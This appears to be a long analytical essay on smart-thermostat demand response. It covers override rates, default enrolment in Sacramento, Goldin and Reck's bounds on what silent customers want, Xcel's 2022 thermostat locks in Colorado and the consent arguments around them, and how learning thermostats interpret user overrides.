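The override rate is weaker evidence about the feature than it seems. Households overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days, rising to over 6% when it was hotter than 80°F outside and falling to 2.8% when it stayed below 70°F. The averages Blonz and colleagues cite for the 5% cover the period before eco+ arrived, when people were overriding their own schedules. The count also leaves out days when someone had already put the thermostat on hold by 10 a.m. Holds took up about a third of daytime hours in both groups before the launch. A better test of people's reaction to the feature would be whether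 overrides became more frequent in the encouraged group than in the control group after 6 August.

The slider offers some support for the researchers' view. At the start, 42% of households picked their own setting, and later changes went in both directions, which inertia alone would not explain. But 69% of the households that started at 4 were still there in January. Some presumably wanted 4, and others would have kept whatever number they were given. ecobee could separate them by starting half of its new users at 2 and half at 4. If the two halves ended up with similar settings, the slider would be a good guide to what people want.

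Georgia Tech (2024), where one of the researchers works, said the findings show that people are "willing to sacrifice comfort and control" for small savings. This fairly describes households that chose 5 on the slider and kept it there. For the rest, the data show only that people who had agreed to the feature in general terms rarely interrupted it.

A new trial may provide better evidence of how much people value comfort. Brown, Myers and Shaffer (2026), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Willingness to Accept Discomfort*, plan to randomly divide up to 900 households into four groups and give each group different kinds of peak-price events until June 2027. They will record how long the air conditioning or heating runs and how often people opt out of an event. The registration doesn't specify what will vary between events. If the payment varies while the effort of opting out stays the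 same, the researchers can estimate the value of comfort by comparing opt-outs at different payments, without guessing the effort.

### Gains for the household and for the grid

Each household saves little, but the combined savings can help the grid. In 2017, Ontario planned to give away 100,000 smart thermostats. Blonz and colleagues calculate that if 24% of those households activated the price feature, as in their experiment, demand between four and five in the afternoon would fall by 8 to 11 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a small gas plant built for peak hours. If half activated it, demand would fall by 17 to 23 megawatts. Automatically filling in a customer's tariff could therefore help the grid more than persuading existing users to accept a higher slider setting.

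A household's bill savings can differ considerably from the savings to society. A household with a less efficient air conditioner saves C$27 over the summer. If supplying the power would have cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, society saves only C$10, based on Blonz and colleagues' figures. The electricity system no longer collects the other C$17 from this household and may have to collect it from others. If the power would have cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, society saves C$30, more than the household does. Neither the household's savings nor society's account for the discomfort.

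The cost of supply also varies from day to day, while the time-of-use price doesn't. *Do Time-of-Use Prices Deliver Energy Savings at the Right Time?*, from the blog agdatanews, points out that demand peaks on the hottest days but the higher price applies every day. Because the feature follows the price, it may let an occupied living room get warmer on a mild weekday when the grid has plenty of spare power.

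Programmes that respond only to occasional grid events adjust thermostats far less often than the daily price feature. In the Ontario pilot, Herter and Houle measured an average saving of 1.0 kilowatt per home during a grid event, compared with 0.52 kilowatts at peak on ordinary days when the temperature reached 92°F. They also found that the daily feature halved the additional reduction available from an event, because it had already lowered electricity use, but demand during the event ended up just as low. Ontario's Peak Perks programme now pays $75 to households that enrol a thermostat in such events, according to ecobee. That is well above the C$20 to C$27 that the price feature saved over the summer of 2019.

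The daily feature still benefits a household that is out all day, since it saves a little money without making anyone uncomfortable. A retired couple at home in the afternoon saves roughly the same amount but feels nearly all of the heat, yet eco+ offered both households the same default of 4. ecobee could use its motion sensors to tell them apart, then suggest a lower setting to people who are usually home or ask them whether saving 30 cents a day is worth the heat.

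## What silence shows when thermostats act automatically

The Ontario experiment showed how seldom people interrupted an automatic feature, but it didn't measure how much effort interrupting took. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) varied who had to make the effort. They gave some Canadian households equipment that cut electricity use unless somebody stopped it. Other households got the same equipment but had to switch things off themselves. Most people in both groups did nothing, so the first group saved far more electricity.

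### Three ways to respond to the same event

The researchers worked with a large Canadian utility and 1,661 homeowners who had already downloaded its energy app. Every home had an electric water heater, electric baseboard heating or a fast charger for an electric car. The researchers randomly chose which households to invite to an automated programme, an app-controlled programme or a manual one, and kept two further groups for comparison.

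Households that joined received about three events a month for up to 17 months, ending in June 2023. Each event lasted three hours, in the morning or the evening, and the utility announced it 21 hours ahead and again two hours ahead. A household earned C$1 for using 10% less than its recent average, C$2 for 30% less and C$3 for 50% less. Some evening events paid up to C$6. Each household had its own random schedule, so the researchers could compare homes with and without an event at the same hour.

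In the automated homes, the utility turned down the thermostats, switched off the water heater and delayed the car's charging. People could withdraw all their devices before an event by pressing a button in the app, or release one device during it. Bailey and colleagues call these overrides opt-outs. App-controlled homes had the same equipment, but residents had to operate it themselves. Manual homes had no new controls.

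| | Automated | App-controlled | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households invited | 423 | 382 | 409 |
| Households that joined | 177 (42%) | 184 (48%) | 242 (59%) |
| Change in electricity use during events | −26.3% | −4.8% | −5.3% |
| Change on days when nobody opened the app | −21.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Change on days when somebody opened the app | −24.6% | −5.9% | −5.6% |
| Households with a statistically clear reduction | 80% | 20% | 18% |

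(The last three rows use a separate estimate for each household, so they don't average out to the row above them.)

Automation cut energy use five times as much as either alternative, and remote control alone added no savings. In morning events the app-controlled homes seemed to do worse than the manual ones, but that gap disappears when the researchers compare each programme only with itself.

Different kinds of people might have accepted each offer, so Bailey and colleagues also averaged over everyone they had invited, as in the California experiments. The reductions were then 13.7% for automation, 3.7% for app control and 2.8% for manual response, so differences in who joined don't explain the result. These households were probably all more interested in energy than most, since the utility had emailed about 306,000 customers to find about 9,000 app users.

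Automation worked mainly by getting more households to respond at all. Slides for a June 2026 talk, also titled *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2026), report how many households responded separately from how much each one saved. By a stricter statistical test than the one in the table, 77% of automated households reliably cut their use, compared with 17% of app-controlled and 15% of manual ones. Among the households that did, the average cuts were about 32%, 27% and 23%, respectively.

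### Attention and effort

Inattention explains only part of the weak response in the app-controlled homes. These homes saved more on days when somebody opened the app, but even then, when the residents had probably seen that an event was coming, they saved only about a quarter as much as the automated homes.

Using the controls took some effort. Residents could programme their thermostats in advance, but the app could not schedule a water heater or car charger to switch off. Someone had to switch the device off before or during each event, then turn it back on later or schedule it to turn on. Only 20 app-controlled households reached the top quarter of savers. They opened the app on 54% of days on average, compared with 32% for automated households in the top quarter. In a typical month, a household that cut its use by 30% at every event would have earned about C$7.

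Higher payments had no detectable effect in any programme. Bailey and colleagues think this suggests that the obstacle was effort, not too little money. They acknowledge that the test was limited, because the better-paid events offered nothing extra for a 10% cut and only C$1 more for a 30% cut.

At the end, 71% of participants answered a survey about their income and whether responding had been worth their time. Households earning C$150,000 or more cut their use by about ten percentage points less than those earning under C$50,000, after adjusting for programme and appliances. The researchers suggest that richer people's time is worth more to them. C$2 may also matter more to a poorer household. If effort is the reason, income should matter much less in the automated homes, but the published analysis combines all three programmes, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

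The automated and app-controlled programmes differed in who did the work and in what happened when the household did nothing. In the automated programme, the utility did the work, and a household that did nothing reduced its use. In the app-controlled programme, the household did the work, and its use stayed normal if it did nothing. A fourth programme could have separated the effects of these differences by having the utility do all the work, but only after the household tapped "yes" for each event. Savings of nearly 26% would have meant that the work was the main obstacle, while savings of only about 5% would have meant that the default mattered more.

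### Relief from a chore or an unwanted cost

People may leave an automatic thermostat change in place whether it spared them a chore and gave them something they wanted or took something they would not have offered, so silence alone doesn't show which happened.

In Ontario, the effort of overriding could stop a household from doing so even when the saving wasn't worth the lost comfort. In the app-controlled homes, the effort of switching devices off could also stop people who would have gained from responding. If the effort is the same in both programmes and outweighs whatever the household stands to gain or lose, the household does nothing in either.

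Suppose the payment is $2 and acting is $3 worth of trouble. A household that loses $1 worth of comfort gains $1 from automation that it would otherwise have passed up. A household that loses $4 worth of comfort ends up $2 worse off after every event, but it doesn't override because overriding would leave it $3 worse off. Neither household overrides, so the utility's records look the same for both.

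Several findings support the idea that automation spared people a chore. Almost as many households accepted automation as app control, and failed installations account for part of the shortfall against the manual programme. Automation also delayed much of the electricity use rather than preventing it. In the two hours after an event, automated homes used about 23% more than normal. If normal hourly use is about the same during and after an event, this extra use offset nearly 60% of the saving. People may not notice that their water tank reheats at eight instead of six, and Bailey and colleagues found that automation made the biggest difference for water heaters.

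Overrides were also rare, at 4%, but this is a share of devices, not homes. In the automated group, 68% of homes had electric baseboard heating, 75% had an electric water heater and 25% had an electric car. If each home with baseboard heating had four connected thermostats, the average home had about 3.7 devices. Somebody could then have overridden at least one device in as many as 15% of household events, similar to the 12.9% that Sarran and colleagues found for thermostats in summer. The share could also be as low as 4%, if people who overrode one device usually overrode them all.

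Thermostats accounted for 90% of the overrides. This suggests people objected to being cold more than to a delayed water heater, though most of the devices may have been thermostats.

The app-controlled households support the less welcome reading, because they had the same equipment, notice and payments but mostly kept using electricity as usual. Some may have wanted to respond, but not enough to bother. Others may have preferred a warm house to C$2. If so, similar households in the automated programme would have been colder without objecting. The slides list people's willingness to hand over control as the next question to study.

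The automated households had at least agreed once to let the utility control their devices. A utility that enrols customers by default lacks even that evidence of consent.

### Enrolled by default in Sacramento

Between 2011 and 2013, SMUD, the Sacramento utility, tried default enrolment with electricity prices rather than thermostat control. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues analyze the results in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (2020). SMUD randomly assigned some households to be invited to join a new price plan and others to be enrolled unless they declined. A large control group heard nothing about the plan.

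One plan, called critical peak pricing, charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, and slightly less than the standard price at other times. The other, a time-of-use plan, charged 27 cents during the same hours every working day. Standard prices were roughly 9 to 18 cents, depending on a household's monthly use.

| | Joined when invited | Stayed when enrolled by default | Still enrolled by default after two summers |
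|---|---|---|---|
| Critical peak pricing | 20.1% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Time-of-use | 19.3% | 97.9% | 92.6% |

SMUD had expected only about half of the default group to stay. To get the 20%, it had sent two rounds of letters, left cards on people's doors and made phone calls for almost two months.

About 76% of customers would therefore stay on critical peak pricing if SMUD enrolled them but would not sign up themselves. Fowlie and colleagues call them passive consumers. Comparing the two groups gives their average response, though nobody can identify them individually. During the expensive hours, default enrolment lowered use by an average of 0.305 kilowatts per household assigned to it, and the invitation by 0.129. The difference, 0.176, comes from the passive 76%, so they saved an average of about 0.23 kilowatts each. The researchers' full calculation gives 0.242, or about 10% of normal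 use. People who signed up themselves saved 0.658, or 26%.

So at least some passive customers noticed the prices and acted on them. Their average saving also grew from 0.186 kilowatts in the first summer to 0.310 in the second, while the average for customers who had signed up shrank. These averages don't show how many passive customers responded, though. The figure would be the same if about 37% of them had responded as strongly as those who signed up and the rest hadn't responded at all. Those who did respond may still have disliked the prices. On the time-of-use plan, passive customers' average saving on the same hot days was only 0.051 kilowatts, or about 2%.

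Fowlie and colleagues found almost no link between how much households stood to save and whether they joined or left. If people had compared the plans and stayed put only because switching was a nuisance, those who stood to save the most should have been the most likely to join and the least likely to leave. Of those who left critical peak pricing, 48% would have saved money on it without changing their habits, compared with 51% of all customers. The 48% figure is rough because only about 30 households left at the start, but the much larger invited groups also showed almost no link.

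The researchers conclude that most people had not worked out how the plan would affect their bills. That may have been sensible, since more than nine in ten households would have seen their monthly bill change by less than $10. Working out the better plan was worth an estimated $3 to $31 over the two years, depending on the assumptions. Some customers may also have trusted SMUD to choose a good plan for them. More customers left the plan after SMUD sent a reminder before the second summer, which suggests that some had stayed only because they weren't thinking about it.

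Fowlie and colleagues estimate that offering critical peak pricing to all residential customers would bring SMUD a net benefit of $55 million over ten years if customers were enrolled by default, and $8 million if they had to sign up. A utility in this position has a strong financial reason to interpret silence as approval.

### Between 20 and 95 out of 100

Suppose a utility enrols 100 people in a thermostat programme by default, and 95 stay. The utility also invites a second, randomly chosen group to sign up, and learns from their response that about 20 of the first 100 would have joined on their own. These numbers are close to Sacramento's.

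The 20 presumably want the programme and the five presumably don't. The other 75 would have gone along with either default, so we can't tell from their behaviour which they prefer. The number of people who welcome the programme could be anywhere from 20 to 95, depending on how many of the 75 do.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, prove that this range follows from four assumptions:

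- The default doesn't change which option people prefer.
- Chance, or something equivalent, decides who gets which default.
- People who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option.
- Nobody does the reverse of the default, joining if invited but leaving if enrolled.

If some people might react against the default, the range widens to between 15 and 100. Up to five of the 20 joiners could be people who would have left if the utility had enrolled them, and all five leavers could be people who would have joined if asked. We can't infer what these people want from the choices they made.

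The other assumptions can fail too. A default may change which plan customers prefer if they take it as expert advice. And if people leave a plan because they misunderstand it, the fact that they left is poor evidence that they are better off without it. In Sacramento, almost half of those who left critical peak pricing would probably have saved money by staying, although they may have valued predictable bills more than the savings.

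Among the 25 people whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 20 want the programme, which is 80%. It is tempting to assume that the silent 75 feel the same way, which would make the total 80 out of 100. But if x is the share of the silent people who welcome the programme, the total is

20 + 75x

and neither group's enrolment figures reveal x. A majority of the 100 welcomes the programme only if at least 40% of the silent people do.

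Goldin and Reck's example suggests that silent people may be less keen than those who act. At a large American company, 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% took part when they were enrolled automatically. Of the employees whose choice didn't depend on the default, 78% wanted to be in the plan. For those who went along with the default, the estimate is 71% if employees of similar age, pay, sex and race want similar things. It falls to 56% under a model in which people keep the default when they have little to gain by changing it. If 56% also held for the 75 silent people in the thermostat programme, 62 out of 100 people would welcome it instead of 80. Choosing a pension is very different from setting a thermostat, so this is only a reason not to assume that silent people agree with those who act.

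### How to narrow the range

As a first step, a utility can randomly assign customers either to be enrolled automatically or to have to sign up. If it automatically enrols 100 customers and five leave, it knows only that between none and 95 of them welcome the programme. If 20 out of 100 sign up in the other group, the lower end of that range rises to 20.

The utility can then make acting easier for a random half of each group, for instance with a one-tap reply instead of a phone call. Goldin and Reck call this a decision quality instrument because it changes how strongly the default sways people without changing what they want. Suppose that with the easier reply, 30 out of 100 join when they have to sign up, and 15 out of 100 leave when the utility enrols them. The range narrows to between 30 and 85. Ten more people join and ten more leave, so only half of these 20 formerly silent people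 welcome the programme, compared with 80% of the original 25. The utility would have good reason to doubt that the remaining 55 are mostly in favour.

A thermostat company could also require a yes or no during setup instead of setting a default. Nobody is silent then, but people in a hurry may just tap the first button. The company can check for this by randomising the button order. If 62% say yes when "yes" comes first and 54% when it comes second, the same reasoning puts the share who want the programme between 54% and 62%. The answers will still be poor evidence of what people want if they can't yet tell what an event will feel like.

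Surveys taken after people have lived with the programme avoid that problem, but only if the silent customers answer them. At the end of the Sacramento experiment, fewer than 7% of respondents disagreed that they wanted to stay on their plan. The survey went only to people who were still enrolled, and 26% of those enrolled by default replied. If 7% of them disagreed, the true share who disagreed among everyone still enrolled by default could be from 2% to 76%. Respondents enrolled by default were also more likely to say they had no opinion than those who had signed up.

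A small survey with persistent follow-up would be more useful. Suppose the utility picks 100 people at random from those who stayed silent in both situations. If 90 answer and 54 of them welcome the programme, the share x is between 54% and 64%, and the total is between about 60 and 68 out of 100, before allowing for sampling error. But the utility can't tell which of its 95 remaining customers would have signed up themselves, so it would have to draw its random sample from all of them. If it reached nearly everyone in the sample, it could estimate the total directly and wouldn't need to know x.

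The survey should let people say they don't mind either way. Goldin and Reck's method assumes that everyone prefers one option, but many of the 75 may have no preference when only a few dollars a month are at stake. The utility could reasonably leave those people enrolled, as long as it asks them again when it makes the events longer or the setbacks larger.

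## Locked thermostats in Colorado

The Canadian and Sacramento customers could refuse what their utilities had arranged, though few did. On the hot afternoon of 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy, the largest utility in Colorado, adjusted the thermostats of about 22,000 households and did not let them change the temperature back for several hours.

### An "energy emergency"

Temperatures were in the 90s that day, and Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal-fired unit in Pueblo, had unexpectedly stopped working. Hollie Velasquez Horvath, an Xcel vice president, told CPR News (2022) that the unit had shut down too quickly for the company to warn customers.

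The households had joined AC Rewards, which paid $100 for signing up and $25 a year for letting Xcel adjust the thermostat. According to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*, 22,190 of the company's 1.5 million Colorado customers took part. Xcel had run 35 events in six years, and customers had been free to override every one.

This time, when Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's house in Arvada, he found a message about an "energy emergency" and a setpoint stuck at 78 or 79°F. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported dozens of similar complaints on social media, some from people whose homes had reached 88°F. A working air conditioner set to 79°F should keep a house well below 88°F. Theirs may have been too small for the weather, or Xcel may have done more than change the setpoint.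 Xcel's terms for Minnesota, which it gave to South Dakota's regulator in 2019, also allow it to switch air conditioners off and on at fifteen-minute intervals.

More complaints followed. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that Xcel had locked his thermostat although he had never joined the programme or received any payment. When Lisa Bledsoe's house in Greeley reached 80°F, she assumed that the air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a repair visit she didn't need. She wasn't in AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that cycles air conditioners on and off.

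Emmett Romine, another Xcel vice president, answered that customers had chosen a voluntary programme and agreed to give up some control. He called the result "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time". Spokeswoman Michelle Aguayo said customers knew about emergency locks when they enrolled and were free to leave, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022).

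### A second report in 2026

In August 2026, Kyri Baker, another Xcel customer in Colorado, could not set her thermostat below 79°F. She told the television station KUSA that she had wanted 75°F so that her daughter could fall asleep, in an interview quoted in Big 97.9's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026). Big 97.9 attributes the limit to Saver's Switch, while KLIF attributes it to AC Rewards. AC Rewards is more likely, because Saver's Switch acts on the air conditioner and does not need to restrict the thermostat.

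AC Rewards in Colorado still pays $100 and $25, but Xcel may have changed what it tells new customers. In 2022 it warned on its website that, on rare occasions, customers might be unable to override an event triggered by a system emergency. On an undated enrolment page, Xcel promises "complete control" and invites customers to "opt out of any event, any time". The page is probably newer than the first lock, because it offers the programme in New Mexico, which 9NEWS did not list as a participating state in 2022.

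On its page for Nest thermostat owners, Google similarly promises Xcel customers that they "will always remain in control". The page mentions "critical" events, which can happen at any hour, but not that Xcel might lock the thermostat. It also describes winter events, whereas Xcel advertised the programme in 2022 as help on the hottest summer days.

### Earlier disputes in California and Texas

In January 2008, California's energy commission was planning a building standard that would have required new homes to have remotely adjustable thermostats, with no override during emergencies. It backed down after a public outcry. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Emergency Load Reduction Program* now pays customers who voluntarily cut their electricity use in a grid emergency.

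In June 2021, Texas residents complained that a programme called Smart Savers Texas had remotely raised their thermostat settings, according to Latin Post's *Colorado Residents Got Thermostats Locked at 78 Degrees* (2022). Participants had joined in return for entry into a prize draw, and some did not realise what they had agreed to. They could still override the change.

Colorado is a better test than California or Texas of how much advance consent can justify, because Xcel locked thermostats and had paid customers for their agreement. California's plan would have locked thermostats without asking anyone, so its supporters could appeal only to the public interest. The Texas programme had people's agreement, of a sort, but did not lock their thermostats.

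### The argument from paid consent

The company's defence can be set out as five premises:

1. Customers knew when they enrolled that Xcel might lock their thermostats.
2. They agreed freely.
3. They can withdraw their agreement.
4. Locks are rare.
5. A lock prevents worse harm to other people.

If all five hold, it would be reasonable to refuse a customer who wants to override the thermostat during a lock, because that customer is asking to keep the payment while dropping the obligation that matters most in an emergency.

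### What customers knew

Xcel had disclosed the possibility of a lock, so Aguayo was right that customers could have known about it. In *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), Xcel Energy told South Dakota's regulator that customers could not opt out of mandatory events. Its Minnesota terms distinguish these from voluntary events, and customers there had to tick a box to accept the terms.

Talarico said he had no idea. In his experience, messages like the one he saw had always come with a way to override them. People learn how a device works mostly by using it, so they are more likely to remember 35 events that anyone could stop than a clause about mandatory ones.

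The newer enrolment page is a bigger problem for Xcel because it promises customers that they can leave any event at any time. A customer who relies on that promise has not knowingly agreed to a lock. Other terms may give Xcel a legal right to lock the thermostat, but the company can't argue that the customer chose it.

CPR News pointed out that the programme's website did not mention equipment failures. This omission seems less serious, because a shortage is equally dangerous whether hot weather or a broken boiler causes it. Still, the company's Comanche 3 power plant had a long history of maintenance problems, and some customers who are glad to help in a heatwave may not want to make up for them.

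Xcel could fix most of this by asking customers separately, when they enrol, whether it may stop them from changing the temperature for up to four hours in a grid emergency. People who said no could still join for ordinary events, perhaps for less money. A year later, Xcel could phone a random sample of those who said yes and ask whether they remember agreeing.

### Who agreed

AC Rewards was voluntary, and about 98.5% of Xcel's Colorado customers had not joined. Only homes with central air conditioning could join, so few people can have needed the $25 badly enough to make their consent doubtful.

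But one person enrols, and everyone in the house lives with the temperature. Baker's daughter hadn't agreed to anything. If Nunley's account is right, the argument from consent fails completely in his case, whether his home was enrolled through a clerical error or by a former resident. Under the Minnesota terms, the customer promises to "reasonably attempt to restrict access by others to the smart thermostat". The clause is mainly about tampering, but it could apply to a customer's husband who wants the bedroom cooler.

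Parents and hosts often choose the temperature for other people. This is usually acceptable because the others can complain, and whoever is in charge can turn the thermostat down. A lock prevents that person from responding. Someone who signs up for the program can reasonably commit their household to a few warm hours, but they can't accept a danger to health on behalf of someone who never signed.

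### Leaving the programme

Customers can leave AC Rewards, but leaving early can cost them money, which is an ordinary condition for a discount. According to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019), anyone who left within twelve months would lose the $75 sign-up credit that the company then offered. Minnesota customers who had received a free thermostat and left within two years had to pay for it or for its removal.

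A customer can leave the programme tomorrow, but the lock is meant to stop them from changing their mind at six this evening. That doesn't necessarily make the agreement invalid. An airline passenger can't get off halfway through a flight, and nobody thinks the airline is holding them against their will. But the passenger knew this before boarding, and also knew roughly when the plane would land. The Minnesota terms don't limit how long a mandatory event can last or how warm the house can get.

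Other Colorado programmes are more definite. On its page for a Colorado Springs programme, EnergyHub promises a change of at most four degrees for at most four hours. According to United Power's *Smart Thermostats*, customers can override any event, but they forfeit their $25 payment if they override five or more in a season. This lets households decide whether overriding is worth the money, which suits ordinary events well. In an emergency, though, a utility may worry that too many households will give up the payment to stay cool.

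Xcel has a softer version of the same rule. When the South Dakota regulator asked Xcel why it should pay customers who could opt out of events, Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it tracked opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them.

### How rare a lock is

By the end of August 2022, Xcel had locked thermostats in only one event out of 36, so the inconvenience is small over the life of the programme. But because locks are so rare, customers who have never experienced one won't have planned for it. Bledsoe's repair visit shows how people can misread a utility's control of their air conditioner when they aren't expecting it.

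A good record also doesn't guarantee that locks will stay rare. A week after the first lock, Romine said that Xcel might use its programmes more if the heat continued. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, notes that the company has projected a shortfall in generating capacity and plans to cover it partly through demand response. Xcel also wants to spend more than $77 million on capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Best, 2026, *Xcel Energy's worries about short-term resource adequacy*). The shortage makes locks more likely, though the new capacity should reduce that risk.

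The frequency of locks therefore depends partly on how much reserve capacity Xcel buys. Xcel has to pay for reserves, but under the present terms it pays participants nothing extra for a lock. If it had owed each participant $10 per lock, the 30 August event would have cost it about $220,000, giving it a reason to look for power elsewhere first.

Customers are also better protected when whoever declares the emergency doesn't save money by locking their thermostats. In Minnesota, Xcel may call a mandatory event only after the regional grid coordinator issues an alert that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. In Colorado, according to the Washington Examiner, the outage met Xcel's own standards for an emergency.

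### What the lock saved

When demand exceeds supply, equipment can be damaged and long blackouts can follow. To prevent this, utilities can impose rolling blackouts, which O'Connor describes as planned, usually short outages that move from one area to another. Xcel calls measures like the lock a last resort before such outages.

The savings in Sacramento allow a rough estimate of how much the lock helped. If each of the 22,190 homes saved 1.32 kilowatts, as SMUD's homes did in their best hour, the event cut demand by about 29 megawatts, or 4% of what Comanche 3 can produce. Most of that saving didn't depend on the lock, because most people don't override. In the summer studies, overrides removed between about 13% and half of the savings. At those rates, the lock would have preserved 4 to 15 megawatts.

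Four to 15 megawatts is a small amount for a large utility, but it could matter to a grid that is close to running short. If a home draws two kilowatts on a hot afternoon, that much power would keep 2,000 to 7,500 homes out of a rolling blackout. At ordinary override rates, about 3,000 of the locked households would have wanted to change the temperature. Refusing them a cooler room is easy to defend if several thousand other households would otherwise have lost power, but harder if a blackout was only a remote possibility. If the chance of a blackout was one in ten, the expected number of homes spared would be between 200 and 750.

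All these figures assume that Colorado homes behave like those in the other programmes. Overrides may well have been more common on such a hot day, in which case the lock saved more power and frustrated more people.

The lock was also justified only if Xcel had no milder way to get the same 4 to 15 megawatts. Spread over all its Colorado customers, that is three to ten watts each, roughly the power of one LED bulb. A public appeal is milder, and Xcel Energy (2025) made one on 7 August 2025, asking everyone to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. O'Connor reports that the appeal followed hot weather and a power plant outage, much the same combination as in 2022. But appeals take time to reach people and don't always work, as California's statewide alerts suggest. When a large generating unit fails without warning, a lock is quick and fairly certain to work.

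Xcel also pays some customers to use less power when demand peaks. If it had already called on them, bought what power it could and still faced a shortage, its case for the lock would be strong. The company told 9NEWS that it wasn't selling power out of state that day, which would have been the least defensible reason for a lock.

### People at medical risk

A few hours at 79°F, one degree above the official advice, are unpleasant but harmless for most healthy adults. A temperature of 88°F could endanger someone who is frail or has a heart condition. Xcel's Minnesota terms contain no medical exemption from mandatory events.

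A blackout would endanger sick people too. Tens of thousands of Xcel's Colorado customers could have a life-sustaining device that stops working in an outage, according to CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out*. Locking thermostats might protect some of them by helping to prevent a blackout, but it might also leave other patients in hot bedrooms.

Xcel can avoid most of this conflict by exempting customers in its existing medical certification programme from locks. Denver7 (2026) mentions the programme in connection with rebates for backup batteries. Even if one in twenty participating homes qualified, the event would lose only about 1.5 megawatts of load reduction.

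A list will miss a grandmother visiting for the week or someone who falls ill on the afternoon of an event, so the thermostat could offer an emergency release that requires no proof. Some people would abuse it, but even if everyone who wanted to override used it, Xcel would lose the same 4 to 15 megawatts as in an ordinary event. Xcel could also release any home automatically once the indoor temperature passed a fixed limit, since the thermostat already measures that temperature.

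### The customer's good and other people's safety

Romine defended the lock by saying that customers give up control to save money and to make the grid more reliable. These two reasons need very different support, and the difference matters just as much to AI developers deciding when an assistant should refuse its user.

To refuse an override for the customer's own good, Xcel would need strong evidence that the customer was making a mistake, and it has hardly any. Baker knew that her daughter couldn't sleep, while the company knew little more than the temperature. The money at stake is also trivial. AC Rewards averaged about six events a year, so the yearly $25 comes to about $4 an event. None of the customers in these reports had asked to be protected from the temptation to run up the bill, and for anyone who did, a ten-minute delay before an override took effect would probably be enough.

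Refusing an override to protect other people can be justified even if the customer is right, and Baker may have been right that 75°F was best for her family. Xcel has to show that an outage was likely, that blocking overrides would help prevent it, and that nothing milder would have worked in time.

Somebody had to use less power because the grid was in danger, but only the agreement and the payment justified choosing the households whose thermostats Xcel locked. If Nunley never enrolled, Xcel had no such justification for locking his. One could argue that Xcel didn't need consent, because utilities impose rolling blackouts on people who never agreed to them, and a warm house is better than a house without power. But rolling blackouts move from area to area, which spreads the burden, whereas the lock fell on 1.5% of customers while their neighbours could cool their homes to 70°F.

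Baker made the related complaint that she was doing her part to help the grid and "getting penalized for it in some way". People who join a voluntary programme become easier to control in an emergency than people who stay out. A separate payment for each lock would compensate them for that, but a flat $25 a year doesn't.

A lock also eliminates override data, because a thermostat that blocks every override has none to record. Xcel could have its thermostats record blocked attempts to change the temperature. It would then know how many people the lock had affected and could call the homes where somebody kept trying.

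## Thermostats that learn from overrides

Xcel's lock left no overrides to learn from. A learning thermostat uses people's manual changes as its main evidence of which temperatures to set. But someone who turns the thermostat down may want a cooler room just tonight or every night, and the device records only a temperature and a time.

### Nineteen homes with an early Nest

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a schedule from its owner's adjustments in about a week, then kept revising it. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 users in 19 homes, and people in ten of the homes also kept a diary for three weeks.

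Nine users said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said it didn't. Many of the nine kept regular hours. One man had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, and the Nest then repeated the change every day. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained. He was pleased with the device in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. Another user had the opposite problem. He wanted the temperature to stay at 75°F for the rest of the night, and called the Nest "arrogant" for changing it back.

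Many Nest users corrected the schedule by hand. Some also changed how they used the thermostat once they had a theory of how it learned. After a week of playing with the device, one man erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and limited himself to three adjustments a day. He later deleted some temporary changes that the Nest had stored, found that it had stopped learning, and assumed this was his fault. Another man entered his schedule manually because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low. The adjustments that reached the algorithm were therefore partly attempts to manage it, which made them a less direct record of comfort.

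Some people gave up on a feature. The Nest switched to an energy-saving temperature when its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours. One user was working at home when the room reached about 80°F, so he turned this feature off. For the next six hours, he still walked past the thermostat every hour to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted turning the feature off but didn't trust it enough to turn it back on.

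Some people with the old thermostats were uncomfortable but did not adjust them. One woman found hers so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than change the temperature. A learning algorithm attached to that thermostat would have recorded no overrides, so it would not have changed anything.

The participants were affluent early adopters, and 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men. Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag a change as an exception the system should not learn from. They admit that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception. The father could have flagged his daughter's visit, but someone who feels cold on the first chilly evening of October can't yet know whether they'll feel cold all autumn.

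### Three designs in British homes

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, tested a button much like this exception flag. For four weeks in early 2015, they gave 30 British households a thermostat and a £100 budget, and each household kept what it didn't spend. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence. Every thermostat lowered the temperature when the price rose, but the designs differed in who decided how much to lower it.

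| Control | Immediate effect | Effect on later temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Plus and minus buttons, manual design | Sets the chosen temperature | None learned; users move sliders for each price level |
| Plus and minus buttons, direct learning | Sets the temperature that the updated model considers best | Updates the model |
| Plus and minus buttons, indirect learning | Sets the chosen temperature for an hour | Updates the model |
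| "Boost" button, all designs | Heats continuously for an hour | None |

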